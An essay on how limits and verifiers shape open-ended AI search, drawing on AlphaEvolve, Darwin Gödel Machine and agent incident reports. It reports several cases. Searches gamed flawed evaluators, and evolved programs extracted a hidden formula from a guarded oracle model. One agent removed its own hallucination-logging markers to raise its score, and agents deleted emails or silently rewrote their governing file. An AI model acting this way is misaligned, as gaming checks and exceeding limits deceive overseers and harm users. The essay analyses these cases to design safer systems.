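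Some systems mark the code a model edits without limiting where it can edit. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes DeepEvolve, which prompts the model to put markers around its changes but lets it open a new marked block wherever it needs one.

Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for a good object, rather than programs that construct one directly. Each program might have 100 seconds to try millions of variations on the best object found so far. This gets more search out of each slow, expensive call to the language model. The evaluator also has to be more robust, because every evolved program is itself an optimizer searching for high scores.

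### A score below the possible minimum

One of the 67 problems concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some pairs. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find how low the triangle density of a very large graph can be at each edge density.

The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already found the answer. A graph with an edge density of up to 1/2 can be free of triangles, because its points can form two groups with edges only between them. At 2/3, the minimum triangle density is 2/9, which three equal groups achieve. Between those densities, the curve of minimum values bulges upwards.

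Georgiev and colleagues searched for 100 graphs that would trace this curve. Each graph gave one point, with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search had to minimize. The search soon reached an area smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a correct answer.

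The straight lines caused the problem. The line from (1/2, 0) to (2/3, 2/9) has a height of 0.133 at an edge density of 0.6, but every large graph with that density has a triangle density of at least about 0.142. Two well-chosen graphs with a gap between them were therefore scored as if impossible graphs filled the gap.

The minimum never falls as edge density rises, and it rises at most three times as fast. The repaired evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve has to lie below all of these lines, so the area beneath them can't be smaller than the true area.

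The table applies both scores to the stretch between 1/2 and 2/3, using graphs that lie exactly on Razborov's curve. Lower scores are better.

| Graphs supplied | Straight lines | Slope-3 bounds |
|---|---|---|
| At densities 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.0185 | 0.0288 |
| The same two and one at 0.6 | 0.0192 | 0.0245 |
| True area under the curve | 0.0194 | 0.0194 |

Under the original score, adding a perfect graph at 0.6 makes the result worse, so the search did better by leaving gaps. With the new score, adding that graph improves the result, and the search converged on the correct curve.

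This fix changed the objective, because the search could still propose the same graphs and the evaluator had already measured the densities correctly. A hard limit requiring evenly spaced edge densities would have narrowed the gaps and removed most of the false gain, but the lines across the remaining gaps would still have passed below the curve in places.

The exploit required no knowledge of graph theory. Georgiev and colleagues had made the task harder by telling the model only to produce 100 lists of numbers. They caught the error because Razborov's result showed which scores were impossible. On an unsolved problem, the same score might have looked like a new record.

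### Limits that make the verifier exact

The search failed in a different way on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried. They let the model propose any function and estimated its integrals numerically, and the search always found some highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

A numerical integrator evaluates a function at finitely many points. If it uses 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else appears to have an integral of 1, although its true integral is 0.

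Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integral of a step function is the sum of each step's height times its width, which leaves nothing between the sampled points to exploit. They did not rerun the first problem, but this restriction worked well on several related ones. On one, a function with 50,000 steps raised the best known lower bound from 0.902 to 0.961. The restriction loses little, since narrow enough steps can approximate any function that has a finite integral.

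A similar limit had a clearer drawback in a problem about how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, which makes it unreliable for checking whether a point is exactly on a line. The team restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts, which made the check exact. But the search could no longer find the arrangements of points and lines that don't fit on a whole-number grid.

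An exact verifier can make it unnecessary to restrict the design space, but it may be slow. For one problem, the team compared a fast verifier that rounded its arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they searched with a coarse check and then tested the winners with a finer one. The finer check catches false winners, but the search may already have spent most of its time improving them.

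A verifier can also be safely inexact if its errors only make scores worse. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest object that can get round two corners in a corridor. Georgiev and colleagues counted only the small cells they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole way. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their estimate of 1.84. The slope-3 bounds worked on the same principle.

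Rejecting every invalid design outright can slow a search. One problem was to find an arrangement of seven identical, infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another. The team scored how far each pair was from touching, rather than counting the touching pairs and giving any illegal arrangement a score of minus infinity. The search did better and ran faster this way, because near misses could lead it towards valid designs. The team kept one hard limit, that all contacts must fall inside a cube 100 units wide, so that nearly parallel cylinders could not score well because of rounding errors.

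### An oracle that gave away the answer

In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. They earned 1,000 units for a correct guess, lost 1 for looking up the function's value at one point, and lost 10 for asking an "oracle" a question. The oracle was a cheap language model that was given the function and instructed never to reveal it. Eventually, programs evolved whose questions led the oracle to reveal the formula. For example, when asked whether a function was periodic, it might begin its answer by stating the formula. The best programs were the ones that extracted the formula fastest.

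Georgiev and colleagues then accepted only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and counted anything else as "yes". Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a program that relies on questions alone needs about 20 of them to identify one function among a million. That takes 200 units, compared with 10 for a leaked formula. This hard limit worked where the instruction had failed, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers. The final programs beat those that could not consult a language model, though they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

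Estimates of how long it takes to set up a search vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues put the average preparation at a few hours or less per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions. Part of the difference may be that most of the 67 problems came with a formula to optimize and a published record to compare against. Scientists with less clearly defined problems have to work out what counts as a valid solution as they go.

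### An agent that removed the markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of loop to the coding agent itself. The initial agent had two tools, a command line and a file editor. It could rewrite its own Python code, including its tools and the way it organized its work, but the language model behind it stayed frozen.

In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent examines logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The agents could not change how the archive worked or how the program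 chose parents.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce hallucination, in particular the model's false claims that it had used tools. The check relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote to a log. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check then detected no hallucinations, and the score went up although the fault remained.

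A narrow limit would have prevented this. The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, could keep its own record of every command, and the check could compare the agent's claims with that record. The agent could still rewrite all its own code. The added burden would be small, because the limit only requires every tool to run through the sandbox.

Freezing all the code that handles tools would also have worked, but it would have sacrificed much more, because some of the system's most useful inventions were changes to its tools. For example, the original editor could only view or replace whole files, while later agents could view selected lines and replace a single piece of text.

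Neither limit would make the objective complete. An agent could avoid false claims by never mentioning tools, so the score would also have to depend on whether it finished the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that the agent cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

### The same score with more or less editable code

Two experiments changed how much code a search could edit while using the same scoring method. In the first, Zhang and colleagues compared their system with a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. The agents this version produced could still change in any way, but the agent doing the editing never improved. This version's results improved in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the full system overtook it on both benchmarks.

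In the second experiment, by Georgiev and colleagues, the task was to write N! as a product of N whole numbers with the smallest one as large as possible. For example, 5! is 120, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, and the smallest factor cannot be larger than 2. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland had written a good program for this problem. AlphaEvolve could run his program but not change it in one set-up, and could edit it freely in another, but the results were much the same. In both cases, the evolved programs used Sutherland's code once, to get a starting point, and then improved the answer by other means.

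Keeping part of the code fixed therefore lowered performance substantially in one experiment and barely in the other. Like the bounds on a robot's legs, a limit on editing lowers performance only if the search would otherwise have gone past it. Neither experiment measured exploits, so they don't show whether a smaller editable region reduces them.

Systems differ in how much they keep fixed. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve a file of several hundred lines. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, with gains across several domains.

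### The case for a freer search

AlphaEvolve's fixed evaluator suits problems with a clear target. Open-ended search has no such target, and Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether anyone can constrain it so that its products are safe. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. The society that lets scientists study anything and share everything might also produce new weapons, while the one that controls what they study and share might never develop the technology. They don't say which arrangement is better, or whether a good compromise exists.

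The argument for leaving the design space unrestricted is that people set limits using what they already know, but turn to open-ended search when that knowledge runs out. The limits are therefore least reliable where the search could help most. Biological evolution had no goal beyond survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. Someone trying to steer early life toward intelligence would have had little idea which lineages to protect.

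Ecoffet and colleagues add a moral argument that tight control can itself be dangerous. Much of what people value, such as justice, love and creativity, would disappear from a society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction. People have these things because they can question the drives that evolution gave them. Similarly, a powerful agent tied to a slightly wrong objective might pursue it to disaster, whereas one that could question its objective might not.

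The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some support on a small scale. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents. A version that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent did worse. But even the successful version had a hard limit on its search, which was that it discarded any agent that could no longer edit code. This rule removed dead ends without anyone having to predict which inventions would be useful.

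Evolution is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it is a single run that took billions of years and also produced parasites and lethal diseases. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the gap between evolution's incentive and human desires also accounts for deaths from obesity and drug addiction.

Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the local ecology without affecting the pest. Breeders choose every parent, while a released species keeps evolving and interacting with other species unsupervised. An open-ended search could resemble either, depending on how closely people select what it keeps.

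Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. One would run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far they diverge. If the copies end up with similar products, a designer might be able to predict a limit's effects. Another would give the search a list of desirable and forbidden kinds of solution. The search would have to find good examples of the desirable kinds without ever discovering a high-scoring example of a forbidden kind.

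### Limits that become outdated

Even a well-chosen limit may not last. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that constraints suited to one stage of an open-ended system can become ineffective as the system gains skills and its environment changes. They define the estimated risk of a future product A at time t as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

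where h(A) is the harm it would cause and M_t is what an observer has learned so far. The observer approves products whose estimated risk is at most ε. Approval fails over time if one product passes this test and a later one exceeds ε.

Their definition of open-endedness guarantees that an observer who stops learning will always meet later products that are harder to predict, but those products need not be more harmful. The formal argument therefore shows that an approval can expire, but not that it must.

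How quickly a limit goes out of date depends partly on what it refers to. Suppose a rule requires the main agent to log every command it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved agents that ask another model to judge their solutions. If a later version let that second model run commands too, the rule would not cover those commands. A log kept by the sandbox would include commands from both models. Rules about what can leave the sandbox should therefore outlast rules that describe the agent, although a sandbox is also software, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in it.

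Sheth and colleagues recount two incidents involving OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. In one, the agent was instructed to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the program condensed the text and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. Hard limits were available in both cases. The mail account could have refused deletions without the user's approval, and the file could have been read-only. Making the file read-only would also have stopped the agent from saving useful lessons there.

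For exploration itself, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search within a distance ε of behaviour already known to be safe, or limiting how much each product may differ from the last. Both are difficult to apply to a search meant to continue indefinitely. With a fixed safe region, the search eventually runs out of new things to find. If the region moves to surround each newly approved product, small steps add up, so 50 steps of 0.1 can end 5 units from the starting point. The region can move safely only if each approval is based on a new test, and testing has to keep pace with the search.

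Sheth and colleagues also describe a trade-off among speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. This can hold only for a system that already makes the best use of its resources, and many don't. For example, when Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines in the graph problem, the search stopped producing impossible answers and began to find correct ones, with no loss of useful novelty.
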